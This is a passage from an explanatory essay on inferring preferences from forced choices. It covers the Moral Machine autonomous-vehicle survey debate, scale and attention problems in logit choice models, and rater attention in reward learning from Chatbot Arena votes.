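| The fit rather than the unfit | 16 |
| Women rather than men | 12 |
| Pedestrians rather than passengers | 10 |
| Whoever survives if the car stays on course | 6 |

The status figure compares only executives with homeless people. In a gender pair exactly one group survives, so an AMCE of 12 points means women survived in about 56% of these pairs. The young survived in about 75% of age pairs.

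Awad and colleagues said the three largest preferences could be "essential building blocks for machine ethics". One of these, the preference for sparing the young, conflicts with rules that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues didn't think policymakers had to follow public opinion on this, but they warned of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. They therefore treated the weight on age as a measure of what people want cars to do.

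### Adding a third answer

A visitor to the Moral Machine website who wants cars to ignore gender can't express that by choosing which of two groups dies. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the Moral Machine therefore found preferences for unequal treatment that most people don't hold. They tested this with samples of 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons that roughly matched each country's population.

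Researchers surveyed 2,352 people about one attribute at a time, leaving out pets. They randomly assigned 1,129 people to a group that had to choose whether self-driving cars should, for example, kill elderly people to save children or kill children to save elderly people. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

| Question | Majority when forced | Chose equal treatment when they could | Part of the forced majority that wanted equal treatment |
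|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | At least 98% |
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% save children | 77.3% | At least 76% |
| More or fewer lives | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | At least 39% |

The last column relies on the random assignment, which should make the two groups similar in their views. Only 2.1% of the people offered a third answer took a side on gender. So of the 87.7% who saved women when forced to choose, at least 85.6 percentage points must have come from people who would have chosen equal treatment if they could. Nearly all of that majority was breaking a tie, as in the scholarship survey, whereas most of the majority for saving more lives had a real preference.

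The third answer was flawed because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. In a second study, Bigman and Gray gave 843 Americans a new version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), and a smaller majority wanted them to ignore age (61.1%). But 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law.

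In a third study, Bigman and Gray had 993 Americans compare whole policies by asking which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether it had to swerve. The other's also depended on age, gender and status. Respondents chose the first car 89.9% of the time. This is good evidence against using age, gender and status together, but little evidence about age alone, because someone who wanted cars to spare children could get that only by accepting cars that also favour executives.

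Bigman and Gray imagine that the Moral Machine had made visitors choose between saving black people and saving white people. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but few readers would conclude that the public wants self-driving cars to discriminate by race.

### The reply

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accepted that the format can affect the results and that visitors had no way to ask for equality explicitly. But they pointed out that visitors could still act on that view, because the two options in every pair differed in at least two ways. Someone who thought age shouldn't matter could ignore it and choose by the lane or the crossing signal. If millions of people had done this, age would have come last among the nine attributes, but it came third.

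This argument is strong for large weights. An attribute that everyone ignores gets an AMCE of zero, whatever answers the survey allows, and the age estimate is far from zero. The argument is weaker for small weights, because a visitor who ignores an attribute has to find another reason to choose. In a gender pair, the only other difference that is always present is whether the car swerves. Visitors who didn't care about that either had to choose by gender or at random.

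Awad and colleagues also objected that the third answer's wording, "treat equally," sounds pleasant, although the same policy could be described as indiscriminately killing children and elderly people. They noted that Bigman and Gray's own rewording reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

The drop was uneven, however. Support for equal treatment fell from 77.3% to 61.1% on age and from 39.7% to 17.9% on the number of lives, but only from 97.9% to 92.6% on gender. Wording mattered most where many people had a reason to favor one side. The wording may not explain the entire drop, because the second study also used a different online panel and didn't try to recruit a representative sample.

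The reply also raises the possibility that people don't have one stable set of preferences for both methods to measure. Their views may be fragmentary, and each format may bring out a different part. If so, neither set of numbers is wrong, but neither can be reported as "what people want" without naming the format.

### The slider data

The reply's most striking evidence came from an unpublished part of the experiment. After 13 decisions, visitors who agreed to help the researchers understand their choices saw nine sliders, one per attribute. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other. The middle of each slider meant treating both alike.

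The results cover 585,531 people. The sliders confirmed strong preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for pedestrians who cross legally. For gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians, where the conjoint estimates were small, the most common slider position was equality. Only social status showed a clear gap between the choices and the sliders. Visitors had favoured people of higher status when choosing between groups but set the slider to equality. Awad and colleagues suggested that the choices may reveal a bias that people would be unhappy to see in a real car.

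Each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's own preference, calculated from the choices that visitor had just made, rather than in the middle. Anyone who left a slider alone was therefore recorded as agreeing with the estimate. Awad and colleagues reply that more than 99% of the visitors moved at least one slider, but there were nine on the page, and moving any one of them was enough to be counted. The number of people who moved a given slider ranged from 190,862 to 581,496, so about two thirds of the visitors left the least-used slider where it was.

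The slider's starting position was also noisy, because each session had only two pairs designed to test gender. Someone who ignored gender had a 50% chance of sparing the same sex in both pairs, and the slider might then start far from the middle. To report that gender didn't matter to them, they had to notice this and move the slider.

Awad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only sliders that people had moved, and found the same pattern. Untouched sliders therefore can't be the only source of the preference for the young. The starting point may still have influenced the answers, since someone who moves a slider may stop short of the middle. Paulo and colleagues suggest that visitors may also have been reluctant to contradict the decisions they had just made.

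Both problems push the sliders towards agreement with the conjoint estimates, so disagreement is stronger evidence than agreement. The most common answer on status was equality, even though the sliders started from choices that favoured executives, so that finding is hard to dismiss. The confirmed preference for the young is less secure. Starting the sliders at random positions would have let the researchers measure this effect directly.

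It is also unclear what the sliders measured. According to the reply, visitors used them to show how important each attribute should be. According to the original article, the same page let visitors edit a summary of their decisions and report the "self-perceived importance" of each attribute in them. A visitor who moved the age slider towards the baby may have meant that cars should save the young, or only that their own decisions had done so.

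### One tie-break, two sizes

Bigman and Gray wrote that their forced-choice results closely matched the Moral Machine's. The preferences matched in direction but not in size. Moral Machine users spared the women in about 56% of gender pairs, whereas 87.7% of people in Bigman and Gray's forced-choice survey chose to save women.

A tie-break can produce both numbers. Suppose nobody thinks gender should matter, but people who have no other reason to choose save the women 87.7% of the time. A question that mentions only gender gives them no other reason, so all of them use the tie-break, and the gap between women and men is 87.7 − 12.3, or about 75 points. On the website, they can often decide by the crossing signal or the lane instead. The computer sets these without regard to gender, so women survive half of the pairs that people decide this way. If q is the share of gender pairs in which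 people fall back on the tie-break, then

AMCE of being a woman = q × 75 points

An AMCE of 12 points requires a q of about 0.16. If people resorted to gender in one pair out of six, the same people with the same tie-break would produce both a huge majority in the survey and a small weight on the website.

The small weight doesn't prove that this happened. If 12% of visitors always saved women and the rest ignored gender, the AMCE would also be 12 points. The two cases are hard to distinguish with the website's data, but the survey with a third answer separates them. It found that at most 2.1% of people had a preference in the first study and at most 7.4% in the second.

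The same calculation gives a different answer for age. The forced survey gap was 96.1 − 3.9, or about 92 points, and the AMCE was 49. If nobody had a real preference, visitors would have used age as a tie-break in more than half of the age pairs, even though they could always have chosen by lane instead. That seems too often for a tie-break. Now suppose that 38.8% of visitors always saved the young, the same share who wanted cars to do so in Bigman and Gray's second study. The others would then have needed age in only about one pair out of five. The website's result is much easier to explain if there was some real preference for the young.

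Status falls in between. At most 15.3% of people in the second study wanted cars to consider it, but its AMCE was 35 points. Even if all of those people favoured higher status, and everyone else always broke ties in favour of the executive, those others would have had to decide by status in almost a quarter of the pairs. The result may be partly a tie-break and partly the bias that Awad and colleagues suspected. Visitors may also have guessed at things the picture didn't show, such as whether an executive had a family.

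These calculations combine data from different groups of people. The website's visitors came from all over the world and chose to take part, while Bigman and Gray surveyed only Americans and Britons. The difference matters most for status, because visitors from more unequal countries favoured people of higher status more strongly.

### Equal treatment still needs a rule

In a forced choice, a car that ignores gender must still hit someone. Bigman and Gray's respondents may have imagined that the car would stay in its lane or choose at random, or they may not have considered how it would choose.

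Other researchers have explicitly offered a lottery. In *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage*, De Freitas and Cikara (2021) found that people were less outraged by cars that choose their victims at random than by cars that deliberately kill members of a particular group.

In *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) tested whether people would accept a lottery even when it does more harm on average. German students first earned money with a tedious task. A decider then had to cancel the earnings of either one person or two others, or let the computer pick between the two outcomes at equal odds. Among 50 deciders whose choices had real consequences, 48% took the money from one person and 46% chose the lottery. When the choice was hypothetical, 34.6% of 52 deciders chose the lottery, though with groups this small the difference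 could be due to chance.

The deciders knew they would learn who had lost out, so they didn't choose the lottery to avoid finding out. They might still have chosen it to avoid responsibility. To check this, Bodenschatz and colleagues asked another 72 students to rate how moral each choice was. Half gave the most points to the lottery, and 45.8% gave the most to taking the money from one person.

They then asked Americans about a car that must kill either one pedestrian or two. Of 389 people, 30.6% wanted it to decide at random, which would kill 1.5 people on average instead of one. All three answers mentioned killing, so pleasant wording can't explain this result. In a hospital case, a computer program had to choose between a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival and a 59-year-old with an 85% chance. Of 372 people, 51.1% preferred a random draw, perhaps because neither choice was clearly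 better.

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that these studies confuse impartiality with the rule then used to decide. Following the philosopher Bernard Gert, they define impartiality as not letting certain features influence a decision. If a car is heading for a woman and could swerve and hit a man, an impartial car may toss a coin, or it may stay on course and kill the woman. Staying on course doesn't give her an equal chance of survival, but her gender doesn't influence the decision.

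Each of 102 people answered nine questions, one for every combination of three dilemmas and three rules. The dilemmas were between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Respondents could always choose to save either one, or they could choose the rule, which was to stay on course, to choose at random, or to alternate between the two kinds of victim.

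| What varied | Chose the impartial answer |
|---|---|
| Rule: stay on course | 76.1% |
| Rule: choose at random | 67.0% |
| Rule: alternate | 61.1% |
| Dilemma: gender | 89.5% |
| Dilemma: status | 73.5% |
| Dilemma: age | 41.2% |

Each figure for a rule averages over the three dilemmas, and each figure for a dilemma averages over the three rules. Staying on course was significantly more popular than either alternative. An opt-out that offers only a lottery will therefore miss some people who want impartial treatment but dislike lotteries more than taking sides. But some people may have chosen to stay on course because they object to swerving into anyone rather than because they care about impartiality.

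The age result differs most clearly from earlier findings. In this study, 58.8% wanted to save the child, compared with 22.2% and 38.8% in Bigman and Gray's two studies. Paulo and colleagues think the wording may explain this, since their respondents had to accept a specific rule, while Bigman and Gray's respondents only had to endorse equal treatment. With just 102 respondents, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between gender and age is far too large to be due to chance.

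The reply argues that visitors to the Moral Machine could have ignored any attribute they liked, and the popular rule of staying on course was available to them in every pair. If 76% of visitors had followed it in the gender pairs alone, and everyone had been neutral about swerving in all other pairs, staying on course would have had an AMCE of about 12 points (2/13 × 76, since two of the 13 pairs in a session are gender pairs). The actual figure was 6. Many people who would accept the rule when a survey states it apparently don't think of it, or don't follow it, when they see two groups of people in front of a car.

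### Which weights survive

The table compares the AMCEs with results from formats that allowed equal or impartial treatment. The two middle columns show how many people still favored one side.

| Attribute | Moral Machine AMCE | Took a side: Bigman and Gray, second study | Took a side: Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | 51 | 82% | Not asked | Favour more lives |
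| Age | 49 | 39% | 59% | Favour the young |
| Obeying the law | 35 | At least 53% | Not asked | Favour the lawful |
| Status | 35 | 15% | 26% | Equality |
| Fitness | 16 | 11% | Not asked | Equality |
| Gender | 12 | 7% | 10% | Equality |

The preference for saving more lives appears in every format, although the lottery studies show that a sizeable minority doesn't share it. The preference for humans over pets probably doesn't depend on the format either, but it has been tested only with sliders. In the reworded survey, a narrow majority supports sparing people who obey the law.

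Only the direction of the age preference is well established. Hardly anyone wants cars to save the old at the expense of the young; in Bigman and Gray's first study, 0.5% chose this. Whether most people want cars to favour the young depends on how the question describes the alternative. A policymaker could therefore cite one survey to support a rule that protects children and another to support a rule that ignores age.

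The weights on gender, fitness and status aren't evidence of what people want cars to do. The status weight is the most misleading of the nine because it is large. When people could decline to take sides, more than half still wanted cars to spare people who were obeying the law, while only about one in seven wanted cars to consider status at all. Yet the two attributes have the same AMCE, so a reader of the original results would conclude that they matter equally to the public.

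All nine AMCEs may still accurately describe how visitors to the website choose between two groups. The problem is reading them as instructions for a car. Awad and colleagues made this distinction for status when they said that people would probably object to a car that acted on the bias in their own choices. The same reasoning applies to gender and fitness, where the most common slider position was also equality.

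None of these studies added a third answer to the Moral Machine's own pairs, which varied several attributes at once and always forced a choice. Bigman and Gray randomised whether a third answer was offered, but they asked about one attribute at a time. A study could follow Miller and Ziegler's design and offer "ignore who these people are and stay on course" to a random half of the website's visitors. This would show how much of each attribute's weight comes from forcing a choice.

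## Fit a choice model without confusing weight, consistency and attention

Well-chosen pairs and an option to decline make choices more informative, but the analyst still has to fit a model to estimate weights from them. A small weight in a logit model can mean that people care little about an attribute, choose inconsistently, or often overlook the attribute.

### Why a logit model recovers only scale times weight

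Suppose a hotel chain asks guests to choose between rooms that differ in whether they are quiet and whether breakfast comes with them. Morning guests and evening guests have the same values, with a weight of 1 on breakfast and 2 on quiet. But the evening guests are tired and choose half as consistently. Consistency, or scale, enters the logit formula as a multiplier λ:

P(pick 1) = 1/(1 + exp(−λ × w·(x1 − x2)))

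Here λ is 1 in the morning and 0.5 in the evening. The two groups choose as follows.

| Rooms differ only in | Morning guests picking the better room | Evening guests picking the better room |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 73% | 62% |
| Quiet | 88% | 73% |

The formula contains λ and w only as a product, so an analyst who fits the evening choices gets weights of 0.5 and 1, and evening guests seem to care half as much about everything. More data won't help, because fully consistent guests with those weights would make the same choices. Analysts usually say they set the scale to 1. Hess and Rose point out in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that this means they estimate only the product.

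Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, describe a low scale as meaning that factors outside the model have a large influence compared with those inside it. An attribute that the analyst didn't record can therefore lower the scale even when people choose carefully, as accuracy did in the earlier rating example.

A quiet room is worth two breakfasts in both the morning and the evening, so the ratio of the two weights is the same in both groups. This is why the renters who tossed coins hardly changed the estimated trade-off between rent and commuting. Ratios stay the same when whatever weakens the link between attributes and choices shrinks every weight by the same proportion, but they change when it affects one attribute more than another, or when the model fits a single trade-off to people whose trade-offs differ.

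### Testing whether two groups have the same weights

An analyst can't tell whether morning and evening guests have the same values by comparing their weights directly. Analysts usually use Swait and Louviere's 1993 test instead, which checks whether one group's weights are a multiple of the other's. *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) sets out the steps. The analyst fits three models and notes the log likelihood of each, which is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the recorded choices.

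| Model | Weights | Scale | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Free in each group | Free in each group | L1 |
| Shared weights | Same in both groups | Free in each group | L2 |
| Fully pooled | Same in both groups | Same in both groups | L3 |

If sharing the weights makes the fit much worse, the groups differ in more than consistency. The test statistic is −2(L2 − L1). In a plain logit with K weights, the analyst compares it with a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. If the statistic is small enough, the analyst then tests for equal consistency, using −2(L3 − L2) and one degree of freedom.

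The order matters because a difference in scale means little unless the weights are proportional. *Incorporating end-users’ voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* compared respondents in South Africa and Zimbabwe. It rejected the hypothesis that preferences were equal, so it couldn't test for a difference in scale and modelled the two countries separately.

Another approach is to assume that the groups care equally about one attribute and use it to estimate their relative scale. *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research* did this for Scotland and Sweden, assuming that the purpose of the research mattered equally in both. The result can depend heavily on which attribute is chosen. Suppose the evening guests' estimated weights were 0.5 for breakfast and 0.5 for quiet. If the analyst assumes that both groups care equally about breakfast, the evening scale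 is 0.5, and evening guests care half as much about quiet as morning guests do. If the analyst assumes this about quiet instead, the evening scale is 0.25, and evening guests care twice as much about breakfast as morning guests do.

The Scottish and Swedish researchers chose an attribute whose weights didn't differ significantly between the countries in a model without a scale difference. That is a reasonable starting point, but it biases the result, because comparing the scales using an attribute whose weights already match will make them come out nearly equal.

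The test can also falsely reject a common model of survey choices and real purchases. Helveston et al. found this in *Pooling SP and RP Data in the Presence of RP Endogeneity* when the purchases covered only a few sets of options.

### Passing the test with different values

A more worrying mistake is to conclude that two groups agree when they don't. In *Discrete choice models* (2016), the working paper behind their 2019 article, *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, Davis, Burton and Kragt simulated two groups of 5,000 people. Each person chose once among three options with four attributes. Group A cared about all four attributes, while group B ignored two of them. The true weights below include each group's scale.

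| Attribute | A, true | A, estimated | B, true | B, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.03 |
| X2 | −0.11 | −0.12 | 0 | −0.04 |
| X3 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| X4 | −0.44 | −0.41 | −0.13 | −0.13 |

B's estimates are close to 0.32 times A's, so the test for equal weights found almost no difference between the groups (statistic 0.02, three degrees of freedom). The next test clearly rejected equal scale. An analyst would report that both groups have the same values but B chooses less consistently. B's choices were so noisy that the data couldn't distinguish a weight of zero on X1 from the 0.04 that the shared model gave.

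The reported conclusion also depended on which group's scale was set to 1, an arbitrary choice that the shared model requires. With A's scale set to 1, all four weights were statistically significant. With B's set to 1, the weights on X1 and X2 were not, although the model and its fit were identical. B's weights are A's multiplied by an estimated scale factor, so their uncertainty comes from both estimates. Davis and colleagues found that the precision of the scale factor matters more here than its size.

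A likelihood ratio test of whether the shared weight on X1 is zero wouldn't depend on the unit, because removing X1 changes the fit by the same amount with either unit. But it still wouldn't show that only B ignores X1. To find that out, the analyst needs to look at the separate models and consider how large a difference could have gone undetected in the data.

Davis and colleagues give an extreme example using real answers from 318 people who chose between ways of compensating for damage to marine wildlife. They deliberately separated out 68 people who seemed to have chosen at random. The test didn't reject the hypothesis that these 68 had the same weights as the other 250 (p = 0.08), but the estimated scale of the 68 was about 0.00000002. Random choices are compatible with any set of weights, so the test result doesn't show that the two groups had the same values.

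Milder cases are easier to overlook. In a survey of 52 people in Chilean fishing organisations, a model with two levels of consistency seemed to show several clear preferences. When Davis and colleagues recalculated the weights for the less consistent 75%, only an aversion to one answer remained significant. None of the 15 papers they reviewed that had used such models considered how rescaling might change the conclusions. They recommend reporting the weights separately for every group, on that group's own scale.

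### Scale that differs from person to person

The problem is harder when every respondent may have a different scale and different weights, because the analyst no longer has two known groups to compare. A mixed logit model handles variation between people by estimating a distribution for each weight, and some versions add a random scale that multiplies all of a person's weights.

Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010) developed one such version in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, after other researchers had argued that much of the apparent variation in people's weights is variation in scale. If that is right, many people who seem to have different values differ only in how randomly they choose.

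Hess and Rose object that the data can't settle this. If scale varies, all of a person's weights rise and fall together, so the weights are correlated across people. But weights can also be correlated for other reasons, as Hess and Train illustrate with incentives to buy efficient appliances. People who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap loans, which produces a positive correlation, while people who dislike borrowing may want the rebate and not the loan, which produces a negative one. Differences in scale add a further positive correlation. An estimated correlation of 0.3 would combine all these effects, and how much each contributed can't be determined from the choices.

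If a model allows weights to correlate only through a random scale, its estimate of scale variation will reflect every kind of correlation, as far as the model's form allows. With eight weights, a mixed logit can have 28 separate correlations between them. The usual form of the generalized model replaces all 28 with one number. A significant estimate of that number shows that the weights are correlated in some way, but it does not prove that people differ in consistency.

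Hess and Rose fitted two models to 17,020 choices by 2,197 Danes between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. In the first model, the weights on time and cost varied independently between people, and a random scale multiplied both. The second had no separate scale but allowed the two weights to be correlated. Both used lognormal distributions, which keep each weight from changing sign. The log likelihoods were −9,326.45 and −9,326.70, and the small gap came from simulation error. Multiplying two lognormal variables gives another lognormal variable, so these were the same model written in two ways. The same result can therefore be read as large differences in consistency between people, or as a tendency for people who care more about time to care more about money too.

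The same data show that ratios can fail too. A plain logit valued an hour of travel time at 37.91 kroner. When Hess and Rose added a random scale but kept the same trade-off for everyone, the fit improved greatly and the value fell to 8.65 kroner. The model could explain differences between people only as differences in scale, so it had to treat anyone with an unusual trade-off as unusually consistent or inconsistent. The value may have fallen because people who always took the cheaper route looked very consistent and so had a large influence on the shared trade-off.

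The objection doesn't rule out all comparisons of scale. Hess and Rose accept models that link scale to an observed factor, such as the difficulty of the question, or that use a separate measure of how engaged the respondent was. Even then, a measure such as education could be related to people's values as well as to their consistency. Some recent studies still use a random scale, including *Scale and rate heterogeneity in the EQ-5D-5L valuation* (Jumamyradov, Craig and Jakubczyk, 2024), which estimated how people value health states. A random scale may well improve the fit in such a study, but Hess and Train's argument applies to any claim that it has isolated consistency.

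### Attributes that people overlook

Scale shrinks all the weights together, whereas inattention can shrink just one. When a respondent ignores an attribute in making a choice, researchers call it attribute non-attendance.

Suppose raters compare chatbot answers and would give accuracy a weight of 3 and fluency a weight of 1 if they noticed both. They always notice fluency, but checking facts takes effort, so they notice accuracy in only one comparison in five. Write A for the difference in accuracy and F for the difference in fluency. The chance that a rater picks the first answer is

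P = 0.2/(1 + exp(−(3A + F))) + 0.8/(1 + exp(−F))

For small differences, 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is about 1/2 + t/4. Substituting this into both parts gives

P ≈ 1/2 + (0.2 × (3A + F) + 0.8 × F)/4 = 1/2 + (0.6A + F)/4

This is what a logit with weights of 0.6 on accuracy and 1 on fluency would predict. Accuracy matters three times as much as fluency to these raters, but the fitted weight on fluency is larger. Taking the ratio of the weights doesn't correct the error, because the inattention affected only accuracy.

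The error matters in practice. Suppose one answer is a unit more accurate and the other a unit more fluent. A rater who notices the difference in accuracy picks the more accurate answer 88% of the time, but across all comparisons, raters pick it only 39% of the time.

Pairs with large differences can sometimes reveal that raters are overlooking an attribute. With a true weight of 0.6, an answer that is five units more accurate and equally fluent would win 95% of the time. If raters overlook accuracy in four comparisons out of five and choose at random in those, it can't win more than 60%. A win rate that levels off well below 100% as the difference grows is therefore a sign of inattention. In practice, larger errors are easier to notice, so the win rate may keep rising even when raters miss most of the small ones.

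It also matters whether every rater overlooks accuracy most of the time or four fifths of raters always overlook it, but the pooled choices are the same in both cases. If each rater answers many questions, the analyst can tell the cases apart by checking whether some raters respond to accuracy regularly and others never do.

### How many people ignore the cost

Researchers have worried most about the cost attribute, because analysts divide by its weight to calculate willingness to pay. If half of the respondents ignore cost, its pooled weight is about half as large when the options differ only slightly, so every estimate of willingness to pay about doubles.

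Genie, Ryan and Krucien studied this in *To pay or not to pay?* among people with chronic pain in the UK, where most healthcare is free at the point of use. In the main survey, 517 people chose between support programmes that cost £5 to £20 and differed in four other ways, such as how well the advice fitted the person's situation. In a plain logit, cost was the second most important of the five attributes.

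Afterwards, 10% of respondents said they had never considered cost, compared with 3% to 6% for each of the other attributes. Genie and colleagues also fitted a latent class model, which sorts people into groups with different weights. They labelled two of the six groups, with 8.6% and 46.5% of respondents, "cost ignorers" because the weight on cost in those groups wasn't significantly different from zero. Another 6% chose mainly by price, and the rest weighed cost against other attributes.

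The share who ignored cost was 10% when people were asked what they had considered, and 55% when the model estimated it. People may misunderstand the question, forget, or give an untrue answer. The model can't distinguish ignoring a price from knowing it and not minding. One person in an early interview took no account of cost because "if it was going to help me, I would pay for it", which sounds more like a low weight on small sums than a failure to notice them. People in the two groups also strongly tended to say that they wouldn't buy even their favourite programme. Someone who refuses at every price gives the model little information about cost, whether or not they looked at it. The 55% is therefore probably too high an estimate of how many people overlooked the price.

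Some of the results suggest that people disregarded a price they didn't find believable. Respondents who had recently paid for similar services were less likely to be in the groups labelled as ignoring cost. Genie and colleagues gave 206 people a version of the survey without cost. The other four attributes kept the same order of importance, but people chose less consistently when the survey included cost. The two samples were recruited separately, two months apart, so the comparison wasn't randomised.

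An analyst can allow for non-attendance in two main ways: set an attribute's weight to zero for people who say they ignored it, or include latent classes in which that weight is zero and estimate from the choices how many people belong to them. When the two methods disagree as much as they did here, willingness to pay is too uncertain to report as a single figure.

Survey design can also help. Jin and colleagues note that some respondents in travel surveys always choose the car, whatever the times and costs. If two of the options are cars, those respondents have to consider the other attributes.

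### Attention that varies between comparisons

In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing studies what happens when raters pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. The model gives the log odds that a rater picks one option over another as

ℓ = η + βΔ

Δ is the difference in value that the rater would find after considering everything relevant. The multiplier β, which is zero or more, measures attention. The default η covers anything that shifts the choice without reflecting value, such as the order of the answers or a familiar format. The formula comes from a theory in which gathering information takes effort and people stop looking when more of it isn't worth that effort. Xing uses the formula as a simplified description and does not derive it in full.

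In this model, attention varies between comparisons but not between attributes. A low β shrinks the entire difference between two answers, including the parts that are easy to see, so it doesn't describe the raters who noticed fluency and overlooked accuracy. If a less accurate answer wins because it is more fluent, β alone can't explain the result because it can't be negative, and the default would have to account for it.

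An even split can mean that the answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way raters rarely detect. A standard reward model gives the two answers similar scores in both cases. The second case matters more for safety, because raters may miss a subtle but serious flaw.

### Right majorities and a wrong ranking

Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. Raters easily see that B is better than C, but A's advantages are hard to notice. There are no defaults, and each pair appears equally often. The table uses one of the levels of attention for which the example works.

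| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Observed share picking the better answer | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A or C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B or C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The majority is right every time. Yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C, so the model ranks B first. B's easy win over C counts for more than A's two narrow wins. (This is the Borda count again, since B has the highest average share of picks.)

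More votes on the same three pairs would make the wrong ranking look more certain. Removing the pair A and C would correct it, because A would then score 0.4 above B, as the votes between them imply. The fitted ranking depends on which pairs people saw and how often, even when their answers to each pair stay the same.

### Cycle sums

The example fails because no set of scores can reproduce all three log odds. Each would have to be a difference between two scores, so going round the three answers and back to the start would have to give zero:

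(sA − sB) + (sB − sC) + (sC − sA) = 0

In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2. Xing proves that scores can reproduce the log odds exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle in the data. One direction follows from the cancellation above. For the other, we can set any one answer's score to zero and find the others by adding log odds along a path of compared pairs. If every cycle sums to zero, all paths to an answer give the same score.

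The condition tests only whether some score fits the choices, so a wrong score can pass. If attention is equal in every comparison, it multiplies all the scores by the same number and the cycles still sum to zero. A consistent taste for familiar formats also passes, because it can be included in each answer's score. Raters who overlook accuracy pass too when the differences are small, because their choices then fit the score 0.6 × accuracy + fluency, which wrongly gives fluency more weight than accuracy.

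### What the choices leave open

Xing proves that choices alone aren't enough to estimate uneven attention along with the values. For any values of the answers and any levels of attention, setting the default for each pair to η = ℓ − βΔ reproduces the observed log odds exactly. In the three-answer example, values that put C first would fit the choices as well as the true values do.

Ruling out defaults helps only a little, because any values that agree with the majority in each pair still fit if attention is set to β = ℓ/Δ. For example, A could be worth 2 or 200. We can distinguish between these explanations by adding an assumption that the votes don't test, but not by using a larger model or collecting more votes.

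Even when the analyst knows how attentive raters were, less attentive raters have to make more choices, because the information in one choice is roughly proportional to the square of β. Suppose one answer is better by one unit, there are no defaults, and the analyst accepts a 5% chance of naming the wrong one. By Xing's formula, the analyst needs at least four choices if β is 1 and at least 82 if β is 0.2.

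### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The dataset has 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. Xing dropped the 31% that were ties and kept only the pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

The analysis splits the log odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they can't, and measures each by its squared size, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total. Some cycles arise by chance, so Xing fitted Bradley-Terry scores, simulated 2,000 sets of votes from them and repeated the calculation. In the simulated votes, the cyclic part averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in one set in twenty. The probability of a cyclic part of at least 4.2% was 0.008.

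No set of scores with one score per model therefore fits these votes, but the misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. No individual cycle of three models stood out. The overall misfit remained when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100. When ties counted as half a win for each model, the evidence for it weakened to p = 0.06, and it disappeared when the analysis also included pairs with few votes.

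The cycles may have nothing to do with attention, because the votes combine many users and many kinds of prompt. One model may beat another at coding and lose to it at poetry, and pooling such votes can produce cycles even if everyone pays full attention, as Xing acknowledges. The test is good evidence against a perfect overall ranking of these models, but only weak evidence about why there isn't one.

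### Choosing a model and collecting more than choices

For a plain logit, the safest number to report is usually a ratio, such as how many minutes of commuting are worth $100, with a warning if respondents may have overlooked one of the attributes. Ratios need more care when the weights vary between people. Suppose three shoppers all give longer battery life a weight of 1, and their weights on $100 of price are 1, 0.5 and 0.01. They would pay $100, $200 and $10,000 for the longer battery life. The average is more than $3,400, almost entirely because of the third shopper, who barely reacts to price.

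In a mixed logit, a normal distribution for the price weight always includes values near zero, and Hess and Train point out that average willingness to pay is then undefined. They recommend a distribution that can't reach zero, such as the lognormal. Analysts can also rewrite the model to estimate the distribution of willingness to pay directly.

A mixed logit that estimates all correlations between weights suits a population whose values vary by degree. Latent classes suit a population with a few distinct types, including people who ignore an attribute. Both allow for differences in scale without separating them from differences in taste. Leaving out the correlations makes estimation easier, but it can make trade-offs seem to vary more or less than they do. Hess and Train cite a comparison in which the best-fitting version varied across ten datasets, so analysts have to test this restriction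 on their own data.

To separate weight from attention, researchers need to record something besides the choice. Xing reanalysed 31,854 decisions by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true difference was known. The most sensitive participant responded six times as strongly to a given difference as the least sensitive one. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but response time gave some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

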